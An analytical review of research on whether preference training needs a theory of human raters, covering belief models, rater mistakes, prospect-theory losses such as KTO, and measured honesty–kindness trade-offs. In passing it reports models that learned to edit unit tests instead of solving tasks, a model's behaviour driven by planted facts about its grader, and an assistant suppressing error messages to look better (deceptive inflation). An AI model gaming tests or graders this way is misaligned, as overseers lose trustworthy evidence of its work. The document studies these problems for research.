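The growth comes from one run, so it could be particular to o3. Another check comes from two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained separately. Both were rewarded for passing unit tests and learned to edit the tests instead of solving the tasks. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions in gpt-oss-120b was 33 points before this training and 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points before and 15 after.

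These results satisfy a different part of the intervention test than the work of Sheshadri and colleagues does. In the o3 experiment, the planting came after the reinforcement learning, so it shows that training had made the model's behaviour more dependent on information about its grader, but not that different information at the start would have changed the outcome of training. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from inside a training run, reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 (2026). Probes showed that the model represented more and less exploitable environments differently, and that the difference grew as training went on. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model had been earning part of its reward by using that representation.

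### A fact about a grader and a model of a person

Information that a model picks up in pretraining is scattered among unrelated text. Højmark and colleagues instead trained each copy of their model on about 20 million tokens devoted to two parties' preferences, and left out the ordinary text that other researchers mix in to keep planted facts from coming up where they are irrelevant. They did this because the model could often state a planted fact when asked but still fail to apply it in a task. Even then, recall remained low in some settings. Slocum and colleagues (2025) had found that planted facts resemble genuine ones in several ways, including how the model represents them internally. But a fact that needs this much emphasis to affect behaviour is a doubtful guide to the influence of a fact mentioned only occasionally in pretraining.

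Neither of these experiments used human graders. The documents for o3 described an automated program that scores code. No human comparisons are known to have guided the reinforcement learning run, so it was not preference training as defined here. In the work on reward-model biases, a language model counted the biases. A policy that can learn to exploit facts about a program could probably do the same with facts about human raters, which are plentiful in pretraining text, but neither experiment tested this.

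Even a planted fact about human raters could involve very little psychology. To act on "the grader rewards single quotes", a model needs to store a preference and detect when it applies. It doesn't need to represent why anyone holds the preference, what they would think on reflection or which mistakes they are likely to make. The user representations are somewhat richer, since they combine many clues into an estimate that affects answers on unrelated subjects, but education and income are still basic demographic facts.

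Belief transfer, which Højmark and colleagues treated as a nuisance, comes closer to a model of people. No document stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted comprehensions. The model inferred this from what the law required and an assumption that a company's leaders endorse the law. It already had some general knowledge of how one party's wishes bear on another's, and used it to decide how to please the party it had been trained to please. That model had been through post-training before the experiment, so we can't attribute the knowledge to pretraining alone.

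## Raters who misjudge what they are shown

Raters sometimes compare outputs while mistaken about what the system did. The result of training then depends on how the training method accounts for the mistake, so these cases can show whether a more accurate model of the rater makes a practical difference.

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the company's robot and Atari experiments. Raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, and the training rewarded this because raters mistook it for a grasp. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the video, which helped raters judge depth.

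Text can mislead raters too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a finding by Wen and colleagues (2024) that language models can convince people with limited time or expertise that answers and programs are better than they are.

### Why a noise term cannot correct the mistake

For example, suppose the rater values a grasp at 4 points and each unit of movement at −1. Suppose also that a real grasp takes two units of movement, while hovering or missing takes one.

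| Clip | What happened | What the rater believes | Rater's score | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | Grasp, 2 movement | Grasp, 2 movement | 2 | 2 |
| Hovering in front of the camera | No grasp, 1 movement | Grasp, 1 movement | 3 | −1 |
| Visible miss | No grasp, 1 movement | No grasp, 1 movement | −1 | −1 |

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the rater picks hovering over the real grasp 73% of the time, because hovering looks like the same grasp with less effort. The rater picks the real grasp over the visible miss 95% of the time. A reward model that receives the hand's position can distinguish hovering from a miss, so it learns to score hovering highest, and the policy learns to hover.

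Changing the rationality coefficient doesn't help. A 73% preference for hovering implies a reward gap of 1 if the coefficient is 1 and a gap of 2 if it is 0.5, so hovering gets the higher reward either way. The random-answer assumption from the Atari work makes things slightly worse. If 10% of answers are assumed to be random, the implied gap rises from 1 to 1.13, because some of the votes for the real grasp now count as careless clicks.

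Collecting more ratings doesn't help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that independent mistakes average out if they centre on a stable preference, but mistakes that lean in one direction do not, even when raters make them independently. The paper hypothesises, without data, that stressful working conditions might shift raters' judgements in this way, but the arithmetic applies to any systematic error. Ratings from a thousand people watching through the same camera would only train the reward model more strongly to score hovering above grasping.

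### Crediting the rating to what the rater believed

Lang and Forré propose keeping the ratings but interpreting them according to what the rater believed had happened. If the designers know that the rater believed the hand had grasped the object, they can treat the rater's approval as approval of grasping. This requires a *belief model*, an explicit account of what a rater believes happened, given what the rater was shown.

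The model describes behaviour by its *features*, the high-level properties that the rater cares about, such as whether the hand grasped the object. Each feature has a *true strength*, the extent to which it is present in what the system did, and a *believed strength*, the extent to which the rater thinks it is present. It also has a *value*, which is how much the rater likes or dislikes it. Then:

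true worth = the sum over features of true strength × value

rater's score = the sum over features of believed strength × value.

The designers know the strengths and want to find the values. Since the same values appear in both formulas, even a rating based on a mistake carries information about those values.

In the hand example, let g be the value of a grasp and m the value of a unit of movement. The rater's choices reveal two gaps:

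- Hovering beats the real grasp by 1, so (g + m) − (g + 2m) = 1, which gives m = −1.
- The real grasp beats the visible miss by 3, so (g + 2m) − m = 3, which gives g = 4.

Hovering involves no grasp and one unit of movement, so it is actually worth −1. The real grasp is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so a policy trained on these values learns to grasp. Even the mistaken votes for hovering were useful, because they showed that the rater dislikes movement.

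The correction is only as accurate as the model of the rater's beliefs. A rater who saw the hand's position correctly and liked hovering would have cast the same votes as one who misjudged it. Lang and Forré note that many belief models can fit the same ratings, including a trivial one whose only feature is "goodness", which nobody could specify without already knowing the answer. The belief model therefore has to come from something other than the ratings.

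### Hidden error messages

This work generalises *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which studied raters who see only part of what happened. That paper represents a rater's belief as a probability for each possible sequence of events. In one of its examples, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed installation leaves the same empty log as no attempt at all.

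Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure gives it a score of −0.6. The rater therefore scores a hidden failure well above a visible one, although the hidden failure is worse.

Lang and colleagues say a policy shows *deceptive inflation* when it looks better to the rater than a reference policy does, while leading the rater to overestimate it more. It shows *overjustification* when it gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less. For example, a rater who is too suspicious of empty logs can teach the assistant to print long ones that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues proved that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that is optimal only in the rater's eyes always shows at least one of these faults when compared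 with a policy that is optimal only in fact.

They also tested a version of training that accounts for the rater's beliefs, using four toy cases and a simulated rater. Ordinary training chose the wrong action in all four. The adapted training chose the best action in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors, even though the training used a correct model of the rater's beliefs. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only the average value the rater places on the two cases. That average is compatible with the rater placing a very high value on successful installations with suppressed errors.

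### When the ratings settle the question

Lang and Forré use *ambiguity* for the uncertainty about the true worth of behaviour that remains when the ratings and the belief model are both known. In their example, a person rates code and sometimes misses security vulnerabilities. If the person never notices a vulnerability in any of the code, its believed strength is always zero and its value does not affect the ratings. A value of +1 fits the ratings as well as a value of −100, so training could end up rewarding vulnerabilities.

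Adding one program in which the person notices a vulnerability solves this. Suppose valid code with no apparent vulnerability gets a score of 1, and valid code with a noticed one gets −4. A vulnerability therefore lowers the score by 5, so a program whose vulnerability the person missed should get −4 instead of the 1 it received. The person still misjudges that program, but the belief model corrects for the mistake.

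A belief model is *complete* when any two sets of values that predict the same ratings also agree on the true worth of every possible behaviour. This holds if the true strengths of each behaviour can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the believed strengths. In the hand example, the believed strengths of grasp and movement are (1, 2) for the real grasp and (1, 1) for hovering. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (0, 1), the true strengths of hovering. The true worth of hovering is therefore the rater's score for the real grasp minus the score for hovering, or 2 − 3 = −1. Raters can make some mistakes, but they need to notice each kind of fault at least some of the time.

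Knowledge about people can also replace ratings. In another example from Lang and Forré, the task is to write stories for a child who cares about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Ratings of four suitably varied stories determine all four values. If the designers already know that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, ratings of three stories are enough. This knowledge is a small designers' theory, and it reduces the data needed much as the assumption about drivers did for the theory-of-mind car.

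Lang and colleagues proved that, when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in what we assume the raters believe causes only a small error in the inferred worth of behaviour. The bound on the second error is much looser when the ratings barely distinguish between different sets of values.

### A belief model that nobody has to write down

Nobody has a list of the features that real raters use, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model of the raters could replace the true one. They answer that it must *cover* the true model, meaning that for every set of values in the true model, the substitute must have a set that gives the same ratings and the same true worths.

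Suppose the rater thinks in terms of grasping, while the substitute represents whether each of two fingers touches the object. If the strength of a grasp is the average of the two contacts, a value of 4 for grasping corresponds to a value of 2 for each finger. The substitute also allows values that the rater does not hold, such as 4 for the left finger and 0 for the right, and ratings of clips in which both fingers touch can't rule these out. A covering model is therefore at least as ambiguous as the true one. But if it is also complete, any values that fit the ratings give the correct worths, so the designers don't need to know the true model.

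Lang and Forré suggest using the internal states of a *foundation model*, a large pretrained network, as the substitute's features. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the network what the rater saw, after adapting it so that its internal states reflect what the rater would believe.
2. Train a linear probe on those states to predict the rater's scores.
3. Attach the same probe to the original network, give it the full record of what the system did, and use the probe's output as the reward.

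For the robot hand, the adapted network would have to represent the misleading video as a grasp, and the original network the full simulator record as a failure to grasp. The probe would then learn from the video that raters value grasping, and would give hovering a low score because the full record contains no grasp.

This would deliberately use the human model that a network learned in pretraining. The network would supply concepts that people care about and information about what a typical rater would miss. Its features need not match the rater's one for one, but some linear map must convert them to the rater's concepts and also represent the rater's beliefs correctly. Lang and Forré are somewhat encouraged by sparse autoencoders, which map a network's internal states to features that people can interpret.

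Adapting the network is the most speculative part. If the rater's view lacks information that no amount of skill could recover, the network needs no adapting. The procedure is then close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model, while learning from the ratings, sees only what the rater saw. If the network understands the material better than the rater, the researchers suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it, or using an earlier, less capable version from its training.

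Lang and Forré acknowledge that a prompt might change only what the network writes and not its internal states. An earlier version of the network would make more mistakes, but they might not be the mistakes a person makes. For example, there is no particular reason to expect it to be misled by the same camera angle that misleads a person.

The work is entirely theoretical, and no later experiment appears to have tested the full procedure. Lang and Forré recommend starting with simulated raters whose features and beliefs are known, so that researchers can calculate the ambiguity in advance and check their predictions.

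### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Raters can also be wrong about what happens after the part they judge. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes the hidden events that Lang and colleagues studied from the later consequences of an interaction, which raters may predict badly. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study a related kind of belief, how capable raters think the agent is.

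Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. A rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer it, and a clumsier car trained on that preference may go over the edge. In their proposed choice rule, raters judge an action by how well they expect this particular agent to do afterwards, whereas regret-based rules assume that the agent will act optimally. Ideally, raters have accurate beliefs about what the agent will be able to do after training.

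They first tested this with a programmed rater and an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. The agent took a random action with some fixed probability, and the rater assumed either the correct probability or a different one. The correct assumption gave the highest average return at three of the four probabilities tested. When the agent never acted randomly, the return was 7.92 if the rater knew this and between 1.71 and 3.49 otherwise. When the agent acted randomly 50% of the time, the return was −7.36 if the rater knew this and −8.45 if the rater assumed no random actions. The exception was 10%, where the return was 1.47 if the rater assumed the correct probability and 3.11 if the rater assumed no random actions.

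Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs change what people prefer. They randomly assigned 259 participants to three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the law and overtaking safely, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious.

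After attention checks, 146 participants remained, and the researchers randomly removed a few more to leave 46 in each group. For each person, they analysed the average of the answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. This means that if we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have the stronger preference for caution than the weaker one. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

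This is reasonable evidence that a short video can change preferences, but it is less clear that beliefs about the car were the cause. Watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general. The researchers tried to check this by asking participants which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 rated how safe the answers made the car sound, and the ratings were lower in the group that saw the crash. This fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out general caution. The analysis also left out more than 40% of the original participants. Nobody trained a policy on the human answers, so the study doesn't measure how much the change would matter for a finished system.

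### Where the account of the rater comes from

In the hand example, hovering can score one point above a real grasp or three points below it from the same votes, depending only on the assumptions about the rater used in training. An accurate account of human judgement, which could come from the designers or from a pretrained network, can therefore change what a system learns.

OpenAI's designers added the white lines after someone noticed that raters were misjudging depth, which took a modest amount of psychology. The lines changed what raters believed rather than how their ratings were interpreted. Dandekar and colleagues similarly recommend showing raters how the agent currently behaves before asking for their preferences. They add that the examples must be representative, since hiding the agent's failures would manipulate the raters.

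In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate how likely it was that each preferred answer reflected a cognitive bias, such as judging "bank teller and feminist" more probable than "bank teller". They then used a lower rationality coefficient in training for comparisons with a higher estimated chance of bias, so these had less influence on the reward model.

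In the main test, three out of four labels favoured the biased answer. A Mistral model trained with the adjusted coefficients chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 1.7% after training with any fixed coefficient. The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. The adjustment added more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge recognised with over 85% accuracy, but at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

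The labels were simulated, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong. The test also can't show whether the judge relied on knowledge of people or knowledge of the subject, because the biased answer was always the worse one. A judge that knew probability theory but nothing about human error could have flagged the same comparisons.

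Giving suspicious comparisons less weight is also a weaker remedy than a belief model. For the robot hand, it would reduce the influence of the votes for hovering, but the reward model would then learn little about hovering from them. A belief model would use those votes to infer what the rater values, and could then score hovering below a real grasp. It would have to represent both what the hand did and what the rater thought it did, whereas the judge in this experiment only had to identify the worse answer.

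## Training methods and tests built on psychological theories

A belief model corrects for particular mistakes by raters. Psychologists also have more general theories of how people choose and speak. In preference training, researchers can use such a theory to shape the training loss, to help interpret what raters' choices reveal about their values, or to help check what a model values after training. Ordinary preference training works without any such theory, so the question is what each use adds.

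### Prospect theory in the training loss

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds a training loss from prospect theory, an account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based on experiments with monetary gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a *reference point*. A loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size (*loss aversion*), and each extra dollar matters less the further they already are from the reference point (*diminishing sensitivity*).

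In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, a gain of x dollars is worth x^0.88 to the median person, and a loss of x dollars is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. Gaining $100 is worth 58, and losing $100 is worth −129. A gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 pays $60 on average, but under this formula it is worth the same as a guaranteed $30.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs no comparisons, only a verdict of good or bad on each answer, such as a thumbs up or down. It starts from the change in an answer's log probability since training began:

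r = log(π(answer | prompt) / π_start(answer | prompt)).

The reference point z₀ is the average r of the answers that the policy would write, which equals the KL divergence from the starting model. In practice, KTO estimates it roughly from answers paired with the wrong prompts. The value of an answer is then

- λ_D × sigmoid(β × (r − z₀)) if the answer is good
- λ_U × sigmoid(β × (z₀ − r)) if it is bad.

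Training raises this value. The sigmoid replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function, which made training numerically unstable. But the sigmoid also flattens out on both sides of the reference point. The weights λ_D and λ_U represent loss aversion.

The main practical difference from direct preference optimisation (DPO) is which examples have the most influence. The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the probability of a good answer. The margin is β times the difference between the answer's r and a reference point, which in DPO is the r of the rejected answer.

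| Margin | Push under DPO | Push under KTO |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (the policy strongly disagrees with the label) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 (the policy strongly agrees) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

DPO updates the policy most on labels that are least likely under the policy, while KTO barely updates it on them. KTO's behavior helps if those labels are mistakes. If they are correct but hard to learn, a model trained with KTO may never learn them, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge.

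### Psychological assumptions in earlier losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that DPO and PPO worked well partly because their designers had unintentionally built in similar assumptions. They define a *human-aware loss* as one that compares each answer's r with a reference point and passes the difference through a value function. They prove that both methods fit this definition. PPO, for example, stops rewarding increases in a good token's probability beyond a set limit. Its designers introduced this *clipping* to keep training stable, but it resembles diminishing sensitivity to gains.

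They also compared four methods on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. At every size, DPO and a simplified PPO did at least as well as the other two, which don't fit the definition, though the difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. Instead of a reward model, the simplified PPO used a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one, and it still matched DPO on all but the largest model.

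However, the definition is very broad, because the value function can be any function that never decreases. A loss function built on the assumption that people value every dollar equally and feel gains and losses equally strongly would still qualify. The four methods also differ in many other ways. The proof shows that their loss functions resemble prospect theory, but it is weak evidence that this resemblance explains their success.

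### Whether KTO needs the psychology to be right

To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example. After instruction tuning, KTO did about as well as DPO or better at every model size. Without instruction tuning, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so on two. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. Human judges preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model.

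The researchers then changed parts of the loss and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each version. These are some of the scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| KTO with equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Value flattens for gains but not for losses | 42.5 | 43.2 |
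| Value is a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Bad answers count twice as much as good ones | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Good answers count twice as much as bad ones | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

KTO did much worse when bad answers counted double, the setting closest to human loss aversion, than when good and bad answers had equal weights. Equal weights are the default, so KTO normally leaves loss aversion out. Some descriptions obscure this, such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which explains the method by loss aversion and then lists equal default weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good examples the same total weight as bad ones or up to 50% more, but they expect giving bad examples more weight to work better for tasks such as preventing toxic answers. The best weights therefore seem to depend more on the task than on how people feel about losses.

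The reference point and the flattening help, but flattening on both sides also limits the damage from wrong labels, which is a good reason to use it whatever the raters' psychology. These tests trained on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset, so there were no human raters whose attitudes to gains and losses the loss function could match.

The definition of a gain is also a problem. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, people knew how many dollars they stood to win. A rater reading an answer doesn't see r and doesn't know how much more probable the answer has become. In a fully optimised policy, β × r is the implicit reward, so treating r as a reward is justified at the end of training but less so before then. Ethayarajh and colleagues also write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text, and they leave open which function best describes those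 judgements. Measuring that function and training with it would be a much better test of whether accurate psychology helps.

Later evaluations have found KTO useful but not clearly better than its competitors. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) tested five methods on emotional-support conversations and found that all of them worked and some did better than DPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes KTO as effective but with an extra setting to tune, and reports better results from its own method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. *SLIME* (2026) describes KTO as matching or exceeding DPO without paired data. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts the KTO loss to feedback from running code, which involves no human judgement of gains and losses.

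Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, added a part of prospect theory that KTO had left out, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. In their example, a 20% chance of the best prize feels like 30%, and a 60% chance of a middling prize feels like 50%. They assumed that people misjudge the probabilities of a language model's outputs in the same way. Their method ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much and regularly updates the model used for comparison.

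With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on fresh answers from the policy produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed set. The new method closed this gap using the fixed set. It also helped on mathematics, where it still worked when new answers were drawn up to 64 times less often. Because a program checks the mathematics answers, human distortions of probability don't affect the grading, so more stable training explains the results at least as well as human perception does.

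### Reading a choice as a judgement of a decision

A false assumption about what raters mean changes the values that training infers from their choices, so it is more serious than a false psychological assumption in a loss, which may do no harm if the trained policy is good. The regret-based rule that Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 is another way to interpret the same ratings.

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward rule predicts that raters will choose each clip half the time. *Regret* is the amount of reward that the decisions in a clip lose compared with the best ones available. The steps towards the goal have zero regret, while the steps away have a regret of 4 because the robot wastes two steps and needs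 two more to get back. The regret rule therefore predicts that raters will choose the steps towards the goal 98% of the time.

If raters do choose them 98% of the time, the two rules lead to different conclusions about the reward:

| Step | Reward if raters add up reward | Reward if raters judge decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 0 | −1 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | −1 |

The summed-reward rule determines only the difference of 2 between the steps, so the 0 is one of many possible values. With the rewards shown, the robot goes to the goal under either rule. If someone moved the goal, a penalty of 1 point per step would still describe the task, but the other reward would send the robot towards the old location.

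Knox and colleagues compared the two rules on human choices in their delivery game, and the regret rule predicted those choices modestly better. It gave the choices people made a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. Both rules led to near-optimal delivery routes with about 180 preferences or more. With 18 to 91 preferences, the regret rule produced such routes more often, so here too a better theory of people mainly reduced the amount of data needed.

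The regret rule assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is harder in fields they know little about. It also assumes that they ignore luck, and so disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even when it wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why training with the summed-reward rule works so well even if people judge decisions. If they do, the reward model learns the values in the middle column of the table, which measure how far each step falls short of the best one. The paper proves that an agent that treats these values as rewards has the same optimal policies as one with the true reward. In simulations it also learned faster,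 because the score for each step already shows whether that step was right.

This holds only if the best action in every situation scores exactly zero. If the reward model adds a large enough constant to every step, the robot does best by never reaching the goal, a problem that fixed-length episodes avoid. The researchers reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by including clips that continue after the task ends.

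They apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Standard RLHF trains each reply as if the conversation ended there, which is hard to justify if raters count only the reward in that reply. If raters instead judge whether the reply was a good decision, their ratings already take later turns into account. For example, a clarifying question gives the user nothing yet, but a rater may prefer it because it will lead to a better answer. The theory explains why training on single replies might work, without changing the algorithm. However, the human evidence for it comes from a delivery game, and raters of chatbot answers may judge differently.

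### Measuring honesty and kindness during training

Researchers can also use a psychological theory to test a model without changing how it is trained. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory of polite speech for this (Yoon and colleagues, 2020). In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight things to say, such as "not amazing".

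In this theory, the speaker weighs three goals:

- *informational*: the listener should work out the speaker's true opinion
- *social*: the listener should feel good about the cake
- *presentational*: the speaker should come across as having a particular mix of honesty and kindness.

The speaker picks each phrase with probability proportional to e^(α × total utility). Total utility is the weighted sum of the three parts, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the phrase with the highest total utility. The researchers estimate the weights that best explain how often a model picks each phrase.

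For example, suppose a speaker with no presentational goal is describing a one-star cake. A listener who hears "terrible" has a 90% chance of inferring one star and guesses 1.1 stars on average. For "not amazing", the chance is 30% and the average guess is 2.2 stars. The informational utility is the logarithm of the chance, and the social utility is the average guess. If α is 4 and only these two phrases are available, a speaker who puts a weight of 0.7 on informational utility and 0.3 on social utility says "terrible" about 85% of the time. With the weights reversed, the speaker says "not amazing" about 85% of the time.

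Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO, for a total of eight combinations. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then measured its weights at regular intervals during preference training.

The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, which emphasises following instructions and truthfulness, led to more weight on information, while HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness, led to more weight on kindness. But the starting model had a lasting effect. Across both datasets and both algorithms, the Qwen models put more weight on information than the Llama models did, and less on how they came across. The choice of dataset did not make the two converge. This agrees with the finding that reward models inherit values from their base models, but here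 the difference appears in the trained policy's outputs.

It fails the timing test, though, because both starting models were already finished assistants. The researchers also made only one pass through the data in preference training, and longer training might have brought the models closer together.

The theory separates motives that a count of harsh and gentle answers would mix together. Murthy and colleagues predicted that sycophancy would appear as a strong concern with seeming kind and low weights on both information and the listener's feelings. They found this pattern in commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI when they instructed the models to make someone feel good. Instructions to be informative raised the weight on information, so the measurements respond to changes in a model's goals roughly as they should. On held-out answers from these models, the fitted weights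 had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. Beating random weights is a weak test of whether these three goals are the right ones.

Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that goals other than the informational, social and presentational ones they use might describe language models better. Choosing the wrong goals would be harder to notice than choosing a poor loss, which leads to worse answers. The fitting procedure divides a model's choices among these three goals even if something else produced them, such as a tendency to pick common phrases.

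## Which claims about theories of human cognition the counterexample refutes

The statement that alignment requires understanding human cognition can mean at least four things, and the success of preference training counts against some of them much more than others:

- *The approval claim*: designers need a theory of human cognition to get behaviour that raters approve of.
- *The content claim*: the trained system must contain a human model.
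- *The error claim*: designers need a theory of human cognition when raters make mistakes.
- *The checking claim*: designers need a theory of human cognition to find out whether training worked.

Only the content claim is about what a network contains. The other claims are about what designers know, so the counterexample refutes them even if the network learned a human model in pretraining.

### Getting behaviour that raters approve of

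Preference training refutes the approval claim. The 2017 team taught a robot to do backflips without a theory of how judges think, using networks that had learned nothing about people beforehand. The builders of chatbots started from networks that had learned a great deal about people from text, but they had no such theory either, and raters still approved of the results. The claim fails whether the human model was absent, as in the robot, or hidden, as it may be in the chatbot. A hidden model would change the explanation of the success but not how much the designers understood.

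The approval claim could still be true if designers' practical knowledge of their raters counted as a theory of human cognition, but it would then be so weak that it would hardly be worth disputing.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in Quanta Magazine in 2022 (*What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*) that defining and solving the alignment problem will require a broad scientific theory of intelligence. The column discusses the robot backflips and quotes the writer Brian Christian, who found it easy to imagine replacing "backflip" with "kindness". Mitchell thought this underestimated the problem because kindness and truthfulness depend heavily on context. For example, we sometimes want an assistant to hold back the truth to protect someone's privacy or feelings. Machines would first have to grasp humanlike concepts, which Mitchell considered AI's most important open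 problem.

As a forecast of what training could achieve without a theory, this now looks too pessimistic. The chat models in the study of polite speech balanced honesty against kindness when describing a bad cake, and changed that balance when told to. But Mitchell may well have been right that the concepts had to come first, since these models had gone through pretraining before anyone rated their answers. That is a version of the content claim. Mitchell also argued that we can't define alignment without knowing how far intelligence can be separated from goals, culture and a sense of self. Winning raters' approval doesn't answer that, because it doesn't show that approval is the right measure of success.

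### Whether the system needs a human model

The content claim is also false if it covers every case of preference training. It is true of the backflipping robot only if the reward model itself counts as a human model, and then it means little more than that a system trained on people's judgements contains information about those judgements.

The claim is much more plausible for tasks about people. The investment-game experiment and the small amount of information in a few thousand comparisons are good reasons to think an adviser needs a human model from somewhere, but they don't show that ordinary chatbot training uses the one learned in pretraining.

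Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind debated whether we should want such a model. Garrabrant thought it plausible that a very capable system for physics would be much easier to align if it did no reasoning about people. Overseers could then treat any such reasoning as a warning sign. If a system has to model people to do its job, overseers must distinguish legitimate modelling from manipulation, which Garrabrant expected to be far harder.

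Shah agreed that the two are close, but was more optimistic about oversight and thought a plan without human models was much less likely to work. A physics system with its own goals might also start learning about people later to get resources. Shah had expected the amount of human modelling to depend mainly on the task, not on the source of the feedback. During the conversation, Shah accepted Garrabrant's point that judging how a system reaches its answers gives it more information about people than judging the answers alone. Shah expected this to matter a good deal for physics but hardly at all for sales, which already requires a detailed model of people.

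The experiments on o3 give some support to Garrabrant's worry, because whether the late version of the model kept its promise depended largely on what it had learned about its grader. That grader was a program, but a model that uses facts about human raters in the same way could look well behaved for the wrong reasons. A human model learned in pretraining could therefore make preference training easier but also make raters' approval weaker evidence that the training worked.

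### Whether a hidden model can explain away any success

A fair objection to the content claim is that whenever preference training works, a defender can say the network must have contained a hidden human model. If no result could count against this reply, it doesn't answer the counterexample.

Looking inside the network does not automatically solve the problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any neural network if the map between the algorithm's steps and the network's internal states can be as complicated as the researcher likes. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. These experiments involved changing the internal states and observing the effects, so that method is not enough by itself. With a sufficiently flexible map, a researcher could match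 a theory of human motives to an untrained network.

The remedy is to decide in advance what kind of map to allow, such as a linear one, and to run the same test on an untrained network. With those precautions, several results would count against the claim that preference training relies on a human model from pretraining:

- A probe predicts raters' choices no better from the pretrained network than from one with random weights.
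- Developers pretrain two networks equally well on grammar, facts and reasoning, but remove nearly everything about people's wishes and reactions from one network's text. Both then learn to give good personal advice from the same number of comparisons.
- Researchers teach two copies of a network opposite facts about human raters, train both on the same comparisons, and get the same behaviour.

The first result would suggest that the information is not present in an accessible form, while the other two would suggest that training does not use it. The closest existing experiments planted facts about automated graders. An experiment with human raters would also have to check that both copies had learned the planted facts, because otherwise a null result would be hard to interpret.

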